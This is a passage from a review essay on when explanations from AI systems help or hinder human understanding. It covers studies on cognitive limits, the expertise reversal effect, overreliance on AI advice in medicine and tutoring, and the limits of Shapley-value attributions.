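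The changes that slowed people down mostly made them less satisfied too. On the first study's ten-point scale, ratings fell by 0.17 to 0.19 points for each extra line. The second study used a scale from 1 (very easy to use) to 5 (very hard), and ratings rose by 0.18 to 0.25 points for each new concept and by 0.05 for each extra line. Lage and colleagues warn that online workers may simply like questions they can finish quickly, since they earn more per hour that way.

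The task mattered too. Answering questions about a changed fact took people roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer than choosing a suitable meal or medicine, and they made more mistakes. Lage and colleagues think people first worked out what the rules recommended and only then considered the change.

### Why naming a concept slowed readers down

People were 8 to 15 seconds faster with rules that repeated a long phrase in full than with rules that replaced it with a short name. The researchers had expected names to save time because they are shorter. In the first study, people also seemed to prefer the rules with the full phrase.

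This is partly because each name needs a line to define it. The sets contained three new concepts on average, so the named versions were about three lines longer. Based on the time added per line in the table, the extra lines account for most of the difference in the first study (10 or 11 seconds out of 12 to 15) but much less of it in the second (3 or 4 seconds out of 8 to 13).

A definition also takes more work than an ordinary line. Readers can skip a rule that doesn't apply to the alien in front of them, but the researchers made every new concept necessary for the answer. To use "windy", a reader has to find its definition, see whether the alien is coughing or checking the news, remember the result and find the rule that mentions wind. When the phrase is written out, she can do all this in one place. Both papers offer versions of this explanation as a guess and propose testing it, for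 example by highlighting the relevant terms to make them easier to find.

A name saves effort when people use it often, but here they had no chance to. In the second study, each name appeared only twice after its definition, and the next question brought new rules. Both papers mention the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind, and a familiar group can count as one item. The letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA, but only for someone who already knows the agencies, and these readers were not already familiar with what "windy" stood for.

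These experiments measured only how much effort it took to read an explanation. They could not show whether any explanation was worth that effort, because every question was about the rules themselves.

### The cognitive window

Researchers can test whether an explanation is worth reading by comparing people who study it with people who study the same examples without it. The idea goes back to Donald Michie, who in 1988 proposed a standard called ultra-strong machine learning. To meet it, a program must teach people what it has learned well enough that they perform better than people who studied the data alone.

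Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turned this standard into a measure of explanatory effect:

*E* = *C*ₑₓ − *C*

Here *C*ₑₓ is the average accuracy on new cases of people who studied the explanation, and *C* is the average accuracy of people who taught themselves from examples. The explanation is beneficial if *E* is above zero and harmful if *E* is below zero. Testing people on new cases prevents them from scoring well by memorising the examples.

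Ai and colleagues then proposed two limits on what an explanation can achieve, one on learning the rule and one on applying it. An explanation that stays within both limits is inside the cognitive window.

The limit on learning treats a person as searching through possible rules for one that fits. In their work, a program learns each rule as a set of clauses, which are short statements of the form "this holds if that and that hold". It builds a clause by picking one of *m* templates and filling its slots with concepts. A template has one slot for the conclusion and at most *j* for the conditions. With *p* concepts to choose from, there are at most *m* · *p*¹⁺ʲ possible clauses. The first conjecture is that any group of people has some number *n* of clauses that all of its members can understand, which gives a limit on the size of the space they can search:

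*B* = (*m* · *p*¹⁺ʲ)ⁿ

Whether a person can apply a rule depends on how much they have to keep track of while using it. Ai and colleagues write each step as a logical statement and count its symbols. Cog(*x*) is the total for all the steps needed to reach an answer when applying the rule to a case *x*. They compare it with CogP(*x*), the total for solving the same case with the smallest set of concepts that is enough to solve it.

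The second conjecture combines the two limits. If *S* is the space of possible rules to which the explained rule belongs, then:

1. *E* < 0 if |*S*| > *B*
2. *E* ≤ 0 if Cog(*x*) ≥ CogP(*x*) for the cases people face afterwards

An explanation does harm if its rule is too large to learn, and it doesn't help if applying the rule is no easier than solving the problem without it.

The first condition is odd in that someone who has just read a rule shouldn't need to search for it among all the alternatives. The number of alternatives makes more sense as a measure of how much she has to reconstruct when she can no longer see the explanation. In practice, applying the condition means counting clauses.

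### A fork in noughts and crosses

Noughts and crosses is small enough to show how both limits work. Suppose X holds the top-left and bottom-right corners, O holds the centre and the top-right corner, and it is X's turn. X can win in two moves by taking the bottom-left corner. This blocks O's diagonal and threatens to complete both the left column and the bottom row, and O can stop only one of them.

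The program that Ai and colleagues used found a compact rule for such positions. The rule is to make a move that leaves X with exactly two pairs and O with none, where a pair is two marks by one player in a line whose third square is empty.

The board counts as 10 symbols, one for the board itself and one for each square. A statement counts as 1 symbol plus the symbols for everything in it, so "X has two pairs on this board" counts as 13 (1 for the relation, 10 for the board, 1 for X and 1 for the number). The matching statement about O also has 13. Once X has a move in mind, checking it with the rule therefore takes 26 symbols.

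Without the idea of a pair, she has to look ahead. O has four possible replies, and for each she must confirm that O has not won and find a winning answer. That makes eight further moves, each adding 21 to the total because writing it down includes the board before and after, and eight checks for a win, each adding 11. The total is 8 × 21 + 8 × 11 = 256, even if she finds every winning answer at the first attempt. Ai and colleagues state only that the pair rule gives a lower total, but this count, made by their method, shows how large the difference can be.

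A real player probably saves less than the count implies, because the count is based on reading the board's nine symbols one at a time, whereas people can see two crosses in a line at a glance.

The rule also has to be small enough to learn. The program had four templates, each with at most two conditions, and two concepts: making a move and counting pairs. That allows 4 × 2³ = 32 possible clauses. The two-move rule takes two clauses, so it is one of 32² = 1,024 possible rules.

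The conjectures give different predictions for shorter and longer wins. To win in one move, a player tries a move and checks whether it wins. The explained rule amounts to the same procedure, so it saves no work and should not help. To win in three moves, X first makes a single pair, which forces O to block, and then makes a fork. A rule for this would save even more looking ahead, but it takes seven clauses to write out in full, and there are 32⁷, or about 34 billion, possible seven-clause rules. If people can manage only two to four clauses, the explanation should do harm.

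### The Island Game

Three early trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect of explanations. The adults already played well, and the German middle-school pupils seemed overwhelmed by the amount of information. Ai and colleagues therefore disguised the game. In their Island Game, players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The moves and wins correspond exactly to those in noughts and crosses, but players can no longer see the lines.

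Participants learned what a pair was and then chose moves in 15 positions, of which five could be won in one move, five in two and five in three. During training, they chose between two moves in each of nine positions and learned which was right. One group also saw text and pictures showing why the right move worked and the wrong one failed. Everyone then chose moves in rotated and flipped versions of the first 15 positions.

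The main analysis covered 58 of 90 online workers, split equally between the two groups. Ai and colleagues left out people whose first scores were unusually high or low. The results fit the predictions:

| Win in | Clauses in the rule | Cheaper than looking ahead? | Result of the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One move | 1 | No | No significant effect |
| Two moves | 2 | Yes | Better than self-learning (*p* = .028) |
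| Three moves | 7 | Yes | Worse after the explanation (*p* = .005) |

Ai and colleagues attribute the harm to partial learning. For example, a player who remembers to make a single pair but forgets what comes next may choose any move that makes a pair, including one that O can block without falling into a fork. She might have done better with her own approach.

The participants' written accounts of their strategies support this. Nobody described the three-move strategy well, but people who mentioned more of its parts tended to choose the right move more often. Few of the online workers described more than two parts, and few students in a second sample described more than four, so Ai and colleagues set *n* to two for the workers and four for the students.

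The test is partly circular because the same experiment supplied both the limit and the evidence for it. A stricter test would measure a group's limit on one game and use it to predict the results on another. Only one of the three rules exceeded the limit, and it was also the rule for the hardest positions, so the number of clauses may not have caused the harm. A standard correction for testing three kinds of position would leave the harm statistically significant but not the benefit. The paper is also unclear about whether the *p*-value for the harm comes from comparing the two groups or from comparing one group's scores before and after training. Finding no effect on one-move wins with 29 people in each group is weak evidence that there is none.

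The student sample adds little. After exclusions it had nine people, only two of whom had learned without explanations.

### Teaching the parts first

A rule that is too long to learn at once might become manageable if the learner already knows some of its parts. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested this with merging and sorting. Merging combines two ordered rows into one ordered row. Merge sort, a standard computer algorithm, puts a jumbled row in order by merging short ordered pieces into longer ones.

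Their third conjecture describes when learning one concept first should help with another. Suppose the second concept takes *u* clauses built from *p* concepts if the learner knows the first, and *u* + *k* clauses built from *p* + *c* concepts if she does not. Learning the first concept beforehand should help if

*u* ln *p* < (*u* + *k*) ln(*p* + *c*)

For a program that can already merge, a sorting rule takes three clauses, with eight concepts to choose from. Without merging, it takes five clauses, with six concepts to choose from (so *c* is −2). The left side is 3 ln 8 ≈ 6.2 and the right side is 5 ln 6 ≈ 9.0, so merging should come first. This is equivalent to comparing 8³ = 512 with 6⁵ = 7,776. Learning to merge first adds concepts to choose from, but it shortens the sorting rule enough to outweigh that.

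The participants worked with pictures of fruit whose weights they couldn't see, but they could compare two fruits at a time on a balance. Half learned to merge before learning to sort, and half learned in the opposite order. Within each half, some people saw explanations of merging. The analysis included the 79 of 124 online workers who had average scores on a reasoning test. Everyone finished with a sorting test, scored by how close their order was to the correct one.

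People who had learned merging first sorted significantly better (*p* = .001), but they had also practised sorting more recently. They trained on it just before the final test, whereas the others had a block of merging in between. Ai and colleagues accept that they could not eliminate such effects. A further sorting exercise for everyone just before the test would have reduced the difference in recency.

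The explanations did not significantly affect merging or sorting scores. The second conjecture predicts this for merging, because the explained rule was already the simplest way to merge. For sorting, Ai and colleagues argue that explanations still helped people find better strategies. They matched each person's comparisons with those made by 24 versions of known sorting algorithms. Of the 20 people who had learned merging first with explanations, 7 used something like quick sort, an efficient algorithm, in training, and 13 did in the test. In that group, answers that followed this strategy scored higher than the others (0.83 against 0.73).

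The study offers some evidence for teaching the parts first but little for explaining them. Ai and colleagues picked out the most distinctive change in each group after looking at many strategies. The group that learned merging first without explanations also moved towards an efficient algorithm, as the number using merge sort rose from two to nine. Based on the reported averages for each strategy, that group's mean sorting score works out to about 0.83, compared with 0.75 for the group with explanations.

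Names may have made explanations so much harder to use in the alien experiments partly because readers had to apply each definition as soon as they saw it. The Island Game players, by contrast, learned what a pair was before they saw any strategy that depended on it. A new concept can shorten a rule considerably, but people need to be taught the concept first.

### Explanations from language models

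Experts wrote the templates for the explanations in the Island Game and the sorting study by hand, and this work has to be repeated for every new subject. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to automate it. One program learned the rules, two language models trained on code described them in plain English, and a third model combined the descriptions into an explanation. Three language models then rated the results for qualities including helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail.

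The rating models rated these explanations higher than those of a model that worked from the rules alone, and higher than the hand-written templates from the two earlier studies, including those for the Island Game. But high ratings did not guarantee correct content. When the researchers chose an explanation for one of the three lessons in their trial, they had to reject other high-scoring texts that ignored the structure of the problem.

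The trial taught people to find a fault with as few tests as possible. Each electrical circuit had one faulty gate, and participants chose which test to run first. The best test splits the suspects as evenly as possible. If a test separates a share *q* of them from the rest, it yields

*H* = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

bits of information. With eight suspect gates, a test that separates four from four yields 1 bit, while a test that separates one from the other seven yields only 0.54. Participants earned points according to this measure. They also faced two related problems, finding a clog in a system of water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

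Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 taught themselves from examples with feedback, 62 also read the language models' explanations, and 42 read brief explanations by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits (*p* = .32), pipes (*p* = .85) or lists (*p* = .41). The highly rated explanations gave no detectable advantage over no explanation.

Ai and colleagues also compared subgroups. Among the 56 people who had done better on the first trial, those with expert explanations scored higher on circuits than those who taught themselves (*p* = .046) and those who read the models' explanations (*p* = .038). Both differences were large, at about one standard deviation. Some smaller subgroups, based on reading time, showed a similar advantage on pipes and lists. The researchers describe these findings as exploratory. The results deserve little weight on their own because the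 three conditions averaged fewer than 20 of the 56 people each, and a single trial is a rough measure of ability.

Ai and colleagues suggest that length made the difference. The expert explanations stated the central rule briefly, while the models' explanations were well organised but wordy, and wordiness did not lower a rating under the criteria used. This fits the cognitive window, but the trial cannot confirm it because the two kinds of explanation differed in author as well as length. A fourth group given brief explanations written by a language model would have separated the effects of author and length. The models that wrote the explanations, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also date from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how well a current model would teach if asked to be brief.

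### More need, but no more room

Experiments with machine learners suggest where explanations are most needed. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) trained artificial agents to find the odd one out among four objects in a simulated room. In a two-dimensional version, the odd object could differ in position, colour, shape or texture. During training, some agents also had to predict short explanations, such as which feature made a choice wrong. No agent received explanations when tested.

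Agents trained without explanations relied on position and colour. They generally never learned to use shape or texture, so they solved the task only when position or colour mattered. Agents trained with explanations learned to use any of these features and solved the task more than 90% of the time. In a harder, three-dimensional version, agents without explanations did little better than chance, while those with explanations again succeeded more than 90% of the time.

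Lampinen and colleagues also trained agents to find an object that differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so any of the three features would identify it. Agents without explanations came to rely on colour. When the explanations mentioned only shape or only texture, agents used that feature in more than 85% of later tests in which the three features pointed to different objects. Since the reward didn't favour any feature, the explanations determined which one the agents learned to use.

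People may likewise need explanations most for patterns they would not notice themselves. But an agent can practise predicting short explanations throughout a long training run, while a person usually reads an explanation once or twice and then has to remember it.

In the Island Game, a player has to consider many more positions when a win is further away, so a good rule saves her more work. But the rule also gets longer, from two clauses for a two-move win to seven for a three-move win, while the number of clauses she can take in stays the same. Only the three-move explanation did harm, although it could have saved the most work.

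A longer explanation is therefore a poor response to a harder domain if the reader is already at her limit. Readers with more expertise may have a higher limit. A writer can also shorten the explanation, but that means leaving something out. Teaching it in stages might avoid that loss. Ai and colleagues suggested this after the Island Game, but their later trials were on sorting and circuits, so they never tested whether people could learn the three-move rule in parts.

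## What the audience already knows

Readers who know a subject well can probably take in a longer explanation than beginners can, but they may have less use for it, because prior knowledge makes some explanations redundant. Prior knowledge also lets readers judge whether an explanation is right.

Suppose a gardening program recommends cutting back a hydrangea in March because "it flowers on new wood". A beginner can't tell whether that is true of her plant, so she has to take the reason on trust. A keen amateur knows that some hydrangeas flower on new wood and others on old, so she looks at hers and sees that the advice is for the wrong variety. A nurseryman who prunes hundreds every spring already knew what to do, so reading the reason only wasted his time.

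### The expertise reversal effect

Educational psychologists have found that explanations that help beginners can be redundant for people who know more, and can hinder their learning. Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller (1998), in *Levels of Expertise and Instructional Design*, taught trainee electricians with wiring diagrams, some with short explanations next to the parts they described and others with no text. Beginners learned more from the diagrams with text, but as trainees gained experience, this advantage shrank and then reversed. Kalyuga and other colleagues later named this pattern the expertise reversal effect.

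The usual account of the effect starts from the fact that people can hold only a few items in mind at once. A beginner has to work out what each part of a bare diagram does, and adding text saves her that work. An experienced trainee recognises a familiar circuit as a single item. If the diagram contains text, she tends to read it anyway, because she can't tell that a sentence is redundant until she has read it. She then has to match each sentence to something she already knows.

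The teaching materials in these experiments were correct, so trainees did not need to catch errors in them. An AI system's advice may be wrong, and someone who knows the subject may know nothing about the system. A radiologist, for example, may be new to the program that analyzes the scans.

### Building a house with an AI partner

A similar reversal appeared when people worked alongside an AI in Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building with blocks. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) asked players to build a four-level house from 89 pieces as quickly as possible. The AI could gather materials and make parts such as doors and stairs, but only the player could build the house. The player could not message the AI, but the two shared a chest of materials, and the player could watch the AI's screen live.

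The AI ran on two small decision trees. One inferred what the person was doing, and the other used that inference to choose the AI's next action. Players saw one of three displays:

- No explanation, with only the live view of the AI's screen.
- A status line, which gave the trees' current output in a short phrase.
- The decision trees themselves, with the current path highlighted. Unlike the status line, the trees also showed what would make the AI do something else.

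In the awareness study, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display, in random order. Every two minutes the game stopped for multiple-choice questions about what was happening, how the AI was deciding and what it would do next. The displays did not significantly affect how well people knew what was happening, presumably because they could see it on the screen. Both explanations helped people understand how the AI was deciding (*p* < .05 for the status line and *p* < .001 for the trees). Only the trees significantly improved their predictions of what it would do next (*p* < .05).

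In the teaming study, 30 players with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience built the house themselves. Each first built it alone and then built it three times with the AI, once with each display. Paleja and colleagues told the players they were working with three different AIs, but the program was the same each time. The solo building times fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster players experts and the 13 slower ones novices.

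Novices finished significantly faster with the status line than with either the trees or no explanation (both *p* < .05). The trees had taught people the most about the AI in the awareness study, but they gave novices who were building a house at the same time no detectable benefit over no explanation.

Experts took longer with explanations than without them (*p* < .05). Half of the 30 players saw explanations of both the AI's inference about them and its choice of action, while the other half saw explanations only of its choice. Experts who saw both were slower than experts who saw only the explanation of its choice (*p* < .05).

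Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts could already anticipate the AI. The researchers had tuned it in a pilot study to be a cooperative partner, so it probably did roughly what an experienced player would expect. Reading the display then took the experts' attention away from building and gave them little useful information.

The evidence for this is thin. The researchers divided the players into experts and novices after seeing their building times, and both groups were small. The test that showed experts slowing down has 33 degrees of freedom, which suggests that it treated two comparisons from each of the 17 experts as 34 independent observations. If so, the result is weaker than its *p*-value implies. The teaming study did not measure awareness, because stopping to ask questions would have disrupted the building. It can't show whether the experts already understood the AI without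 the display, or whether the display taught them something that was not worth the time.

One way to test the proposed explanation would be to give the AI an odd strategy, such as hoarding stone until the roof is finished. Experienced players couldn't guess this strategy in advance, so the status line should help them too.

### Reoffending and forest cover

Explanations can also work better for people who know more. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) compared two prediction tasks. In one, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending.

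For each of 32 cases, participants made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and then made a final one. A control group saw no explanation. Four other groups each saw one kind: how much each fact affects the model's predictions in general, a feature attribution for the particular prediction (which Wang and Yin call feature contribution), similar cases with known outcomes, or counterfactuals.

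Wang and Yin wanted explanations to help people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain and rely on it appropriately. When people predicted reoffending, feature contributions met more of these aims than the other explanations, and they helped people rely on the model more appropriately. They didn't improve reliance when people predicted forest cover, a task where many of the explanations met none of the three aims.

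A feature contribution might be more useful when a model predicts reoffending than when it predicts tree species. If it shows that ten previous convictions pushed the model towards predicting another offence, most people have some idea whether that is a good reason. Few people know whether an elevation of 2,900 metres is a good reason to predict spruce. Prior knowledge makes the reason easier to check by giving people something to compare it with.

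The tasks also differed in their facts, models and subject matter, so the difference in knowledge may not have caused the difference in results. People who say they know more about a subject also may not actually know more. Most people have opinions about crime, and some of those opinions are wrong. Someone who believes that older defendants are more dangerous would reject a correct prediction that gave a 60-year-old man a low score. Familiarity with a subject helps people judge explanations only when their beliefs about it are roughly true.

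### Why the two results are compatible

Knowledge seems to have hindered people playing Minecraft and helped people predicting reoffending, but the two groups knew different things. The Minecraft experts could probably guess most of what the display showed them. The people judging defendants knew something about crime but not how the model had weighed a particular defendant's record, so the explanation was new to them.

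The explanations also served different purposes. The Minecraft display accurately described what the AI was doing, so players had no errors to catch. A model that predicts reoffending is sometimes wrong, and people had to decide when to reject its prediction, which makes the ability to judge a reason much more useful.

Reading explanations also interfered more with the task in Minecraft. A player who read the decision trees had to stop looking at the house while being timed, whereas someone predicting whether a defendant will reoffend has nothing else to do while reading.

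Expertise should therefore help when an explanation contains something the expert doesn't know but can judge, and hinder when the explanation repeats what she knows and takes time she needs for something else. This account fits both studies, but neither tested it. Most studies use a single label, such as "expert", to cover both what people know about the subject and what they can already predict about the system. An experiment could test the account by measuring the two separately.

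### Arrows on X-rays

Doctors provide a more realistic test because their training gives them different amounts of knowledge about the same task. For *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) recruited 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. The physicians in the second group often read chest X-rays but have little formal training in reading them.

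Each physician reviewed eight patients, seeing a short history, an X-ray, written findings and a suggested diagnosis for each. In half the cases, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area that determined the diagnosis. Some physicians read that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, but a senior radiologist had prepared all of it. The diagnoses were always correct. The analysis covered six cases, because one patient had nothing to mark and a technical fault removed the arrows from another.

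The arrows raised non-specialists' accuracy by 5.66 points (*p* = .042). Radiologists improved by 3.41 points, which was not significant (*p* = .120). Gaube and colleagues suggest that a written diagnosis may already tell a radiologist where to look, which would make the arrow redundant. They also point out that the radiologists had little room to improve. Radiologists were right 94.6% of the time when they had arrows and advice labelled as coming from an AI. On the hardest case, the arrows seemed to help radiologists substantially too.

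The study doesn't show that non-specialists gained more than radiologists, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another can easily come from similar effects. The two gains differ by 2.25 points. The reported *p*-values imply a standard error of roughly 3.5 points for that difference, so it could well be due to chance.

The result is also limited because the advice was always correct. The study counted a physician as accurate if she agreed with the suggested diagnosis, so anything that made physicians more likely to agree would have raised their scores. In an earlier study with the same X-rays, physicians often failed to reject incorrect advice. An arrow pointing at a harmless shadow might make that worse, and a non-specialist would probably be less able to recognize the shadow as harmless.

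### Tutors who overruled the AI

Professional experience does not always bring the knowledge a task requires. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 online crowd workers judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise names something specific the student did and credits effort rather than talent, so "good job" does not count.

Everyone took a short lesson on effective praise and then judged 20 responses in each of five conditions. One condition had no AI. In the other four, people saw GPT-4's answer alone, with highlighted phrases, with written reasons, or with both. The AI was right on 16 of the 20 responses in each condition. The table shows three of the conditions.

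| Measure | Group | No AI | AI's answer only | Answer with highlights and reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Tutors | 69.6% | 70.3% | 72.9% |
| Accuracy | Crowd workers | 71.4% | 74.2% | 76.8% |
| Wrong where the AI was wrong | Tutors | 51.6% | 66.0% | 71.8% |
| Wrong where the AI was wrong | Crowd workers | 53.6% | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| Wrong where the AI was right | Tutors | 25.1% | 20.6% | 16.0% |
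| Wrong where the AI was right | Crowd workers | 22.3% | 13.4% | 8.3% |

Without the AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the crowd workers, perhaps because the lesson had taught the crowd workers most of what the tutors knew about praise. But the tutors still rejected more of the AI's answers, both wrong and right. Since the AI was right 80% of the time, the tutors did slightly worse overall than the crowd workers.

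How much the tutors' scepticism hurt their overall performance depended on how often the AI was right. Compared with the crowd workers who saw only the AI's answer, tutors did 9.5 points better when it was wrong and 7.2 points worse when it was right. If these differences had held with a less accurate AI, the tutors would have done better overall once its accuracy fell below about 57%.

Written reasons made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Neither reasons nor highlights significantly changed accuracy. People spent about 6 or 7 seconds on each response when they saw only the AI's answer, and 10 to 13 seconds when they also saw an explanation.

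Even without the AI, tutors and crowd workers made the same mistakes as it did about half the time, perhaps because the responses it misjudged were hard for everyone. Their total agreement with its wrong answers therefore overstates how far the AI's answer alone misled them. The increase from that baseline, 14 points for tutors and 22 for crowd workers, is a better measure.

Chen and colleagues describe the tutors as experts and the crowd workers as novices. The tutors had more experience, but without the AI they performed no better than the crowd workers. The study is therefore weak evidence about expertise. The tutors' results show what can happen when people trust their own judgement more without better grounds for doing so.

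### Teaching grandmasters

If explanations fail experts mainly by repeating what they know, even the best experts should gain from one that contains something new. Chess is a useful example because programs now play far better than any person. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself rather than studying human games, so its play may contain ideas that human players have missed.

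Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such ideas in AlphaZero's internal calculations. They searched for patterns of activity that distinguished the program's chosen line of play from weaker alternatives, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if it passed two tests:

- It had to be new. The researchers compared AlphaZero's internal activity on positions from its own games with its activity on positions from human games, and kept concepts that its own games captured better.
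- It had to be teachable. A weaker version of AlphaZero trained on examples of the concept, and then had to choose better moves in other positions where the concept applied.

Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

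The result is encouraging, but it comes from only four grandmasters. No comparison group of grandmasters practised on the puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the final set. The players could also have learned that the answers tended to be surprising and started looking for surprising moves. The study did not test whether the grandmasters went on to win more games.

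Still, the same explanations probably wouldn't work for beginners. The grandmasters saw sequences of moves, with no text explaining the idea behind them. To learn from such a sequence, a player has to see why each move is good and what the alternatives would have allowed. The grandmasters could learn something new from the moves because they already knew enough to understand it.

### Thinking style and experience with explanations

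People also differ in how much they enjoy effortful thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition. To examine whether this affects which explanations help, Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed data from 242 people in two earlier experiments, one on loan applications and one on job applications. Some participants had seen which facts influenced the AI's answer in a particular case, while others had seen rules or a summary of how the model worked in general.

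When the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, seeing the explanation of the particular case made people with a low need for cognition copy the wrong answer less often and people with a high need for cognition copy it more often (*p* = .041 for the difference in effects). Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy thinking may study the reasons closely enough to convince themselves that a wrong answer is right.

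The finding comes from only 133 decisions, and the reduction among people with a low need for cognition was not significant on its own (*p* = .10). The size of the effect is also uncertain because the paper's text and regression table give different figures. In the text, the share of wrong answers that people copied falls from 28% to 11% in one group and rises from 17% to 24% in the other. The coefficients in the table imply a fall from 81% to 62% and a rise from 67% to 80% for job applications. Differences between the two tasks might explain some of the gap. Both sets of figures show the same direction, but they differ too much for a designer to use.

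Experience with explanations themselves may matter too. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts and images from common explanation tools, such as a heat map of a faulty circuit board, each with and without a guide written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The guides raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust in the prediction by 0.26 points, both on five-point scales.

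People who used explanation tools less often gained more from the guides, as the expertise reversal effect would predict. With each step up the frequency-of-use scale, the gain in understanding was 0.156 points smaller. But frequent users tended to give higher ratings overall, so their ratings had less room to rise. The study measured how well people felt they understood, which may differ from how well they actually understood. Its participants also seem unusually experienced, since 59% said they used explanation tools at least weekly, though some may have been thinking of ordinary chatbots.

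By contrast, the guides increased trust more among people who used AI more frequently than among people who used it less. A designer who asked readers only whether they were "experienced with AI" could therefore give the guides to the wrong people.

### Does tailoring work?

Several of these studies recommend adapting explanations to the reader. Cau and Spano, for example, suggest emphasising case-by-case reasons for people with a low need for cognition, and withholding or rewording them for people with a high need when the AI is unsure. But tailoring requires more than evidence that two groups respond differently to an explanation. The system also has to identify which group a new reader belongs to, and tailored explanations have to work better than giving everyone the best single explanation.

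To test this, researchers would measure what people know before the experiment, use the answers to choose each person's explanation in one group, and give everyone in another group the same explanation. They would then compare the groups' accuracy and time. None of the studies described here did so. Paleja and colleagues could have given the status line to the novices and nothing to the experts, but a rule based on 30 players needs testing on new players.

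Testing whether an explanation helps one kind of reader more than another also takes about four times as many participants as detecting an average gain of the same size, if the two groups are equal in size. Most experiments on explanations recruit only enough people to detect an average effect, so their comparisons between kinds of reader are unreliable.

The evidence is better on what to measure than on how to tailor explanations. Job titles are a poor guide to what a reader knows, as the tutors showed. It would be more direct to ask the reader to predict what the system will do before showing her an explanation. A Minecraft player who can already predict what her partner will fetch next doesn't need a status line. A designer could also test whether a reader can judge explanations by showing her a few deliberately bad ones and seeing whether she notices.

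If people can open an explanation only when they want one, there is no need to classify them by what they already know. Participants had this choice in the experiment on job applications that Cau and Spano reanalysed, and none of the explanations significantly reduced overreliance. Experts may be able to skip what they know, but readers who have not noticed a problem have little reason to ask for help with it.

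## What a short explanation leaves out

A bank tells a customer that it refused her a loan because she had missed two payments. The missed payments may have been enough on their own, or they may have counted only because she was also self-employed. The explanation is the same in both cases, so she can't tell from it whether she could have got a loan with the same record and a salaried job.

How much a short explanation loses depends largely on whether causes act separately or together. Suppose a program scores loan applications using seven yes-or-no facts. A full list of its scores has 2⁷ = 128 numbers, one for each combination of answers. These can be rewritten as an average, seven effects of single facts, and 120 effects of combinations. If each fact adds or subtracts the same amount whatever the other facts are, all 120 are zero and the other eight numbers describe the program completely.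 If the facts interact, someone who knows only those eight numbers may be unable to work out an applicant's score.

### Two switches and a light

Many staircases have a light with one switch at the bottom and another at the top. Suppose the light is on when exactly one switch is up, and each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. The light is then on half the time, so its average output is 0.5 if "on" counts as 1 and "off" as 0.

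Shapley values are a common form of feature attribution, borrowed from game theory. To calculate them, one starts from the average output, reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much each changes the expected output. An input's score is the average change it causes over every possible order.

Learning the position of one switch never changes the expected output here, because the other switch is still equally likely to be up or down. The whole change comes with the second switch:

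| Case | Order of revealing | Expected output | Bottom switch | Top switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both up, light off | Bottom, then top | 0.5 → 0.5 → 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Both up, light off | Top, then bottom | 0.5 → 0.5 → 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Only bottom up, light on | Bottom, then top | 0.5 → 0.5 → 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Only bottom up, light on | Top, then bottom | 0.5 → 0.5 → 1 | +0.5 | 0 |

Averaged over the two orders, each switch's score is −0.25 when both are up and +0.25 when only the bottom one is. The bottom switch is up in both cases, but its score changes sign. Neither switch has any effect by itself, but the scores must add up to the difference between the output and the average, so the method splits the joint effect equally between the switches.

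A dimmer with two switches can get the same scores. Its lamp is fully bright (1) when both switches are down, half bright (0.5) when one is up and off (0) when both are up. Its average brightness is also 0.5, and when both switches are up, each again scores −0.25. Someone who sees only these scores can't tell whether she has the staircase light or the dimmer. If she lowers one switch, the staircase light comes fully on, while the dimmer goes to half. If she lowers both, the staircase light is off and the dimmer is fully bright.

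She would have a clue if she saw scores for several cases. A raised switch on the dimmer always scores −0.25, so if the sign of a raised switch's score changed from case to case, she would know that the switches interact.

### What readers fill in

Readers may not realise that they need such a clue. In an online study, 200 people saw one or more of four types of explanation: a description of a model's structure, a counterfactual, a ranking of features by importance, and a picture of how the model's output changes across different inputs. The researchers tested whether people could tell which information an explanation gave and which it left unspecified. People were especially likely to misread the types they found easiest to understand, including the importance ranking and the picture, because they inferred things that those explanations did not cover.

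For example, a reader who sees "income" at the top of an importance ranking may conclude that a higher income helps an applicant. But the ranking gives only the size of the effect, and the direction might even differ between applicants. The four types of explanation differed in content as well as in how easy they were to understand, so ease alone may not have caused the misreading.

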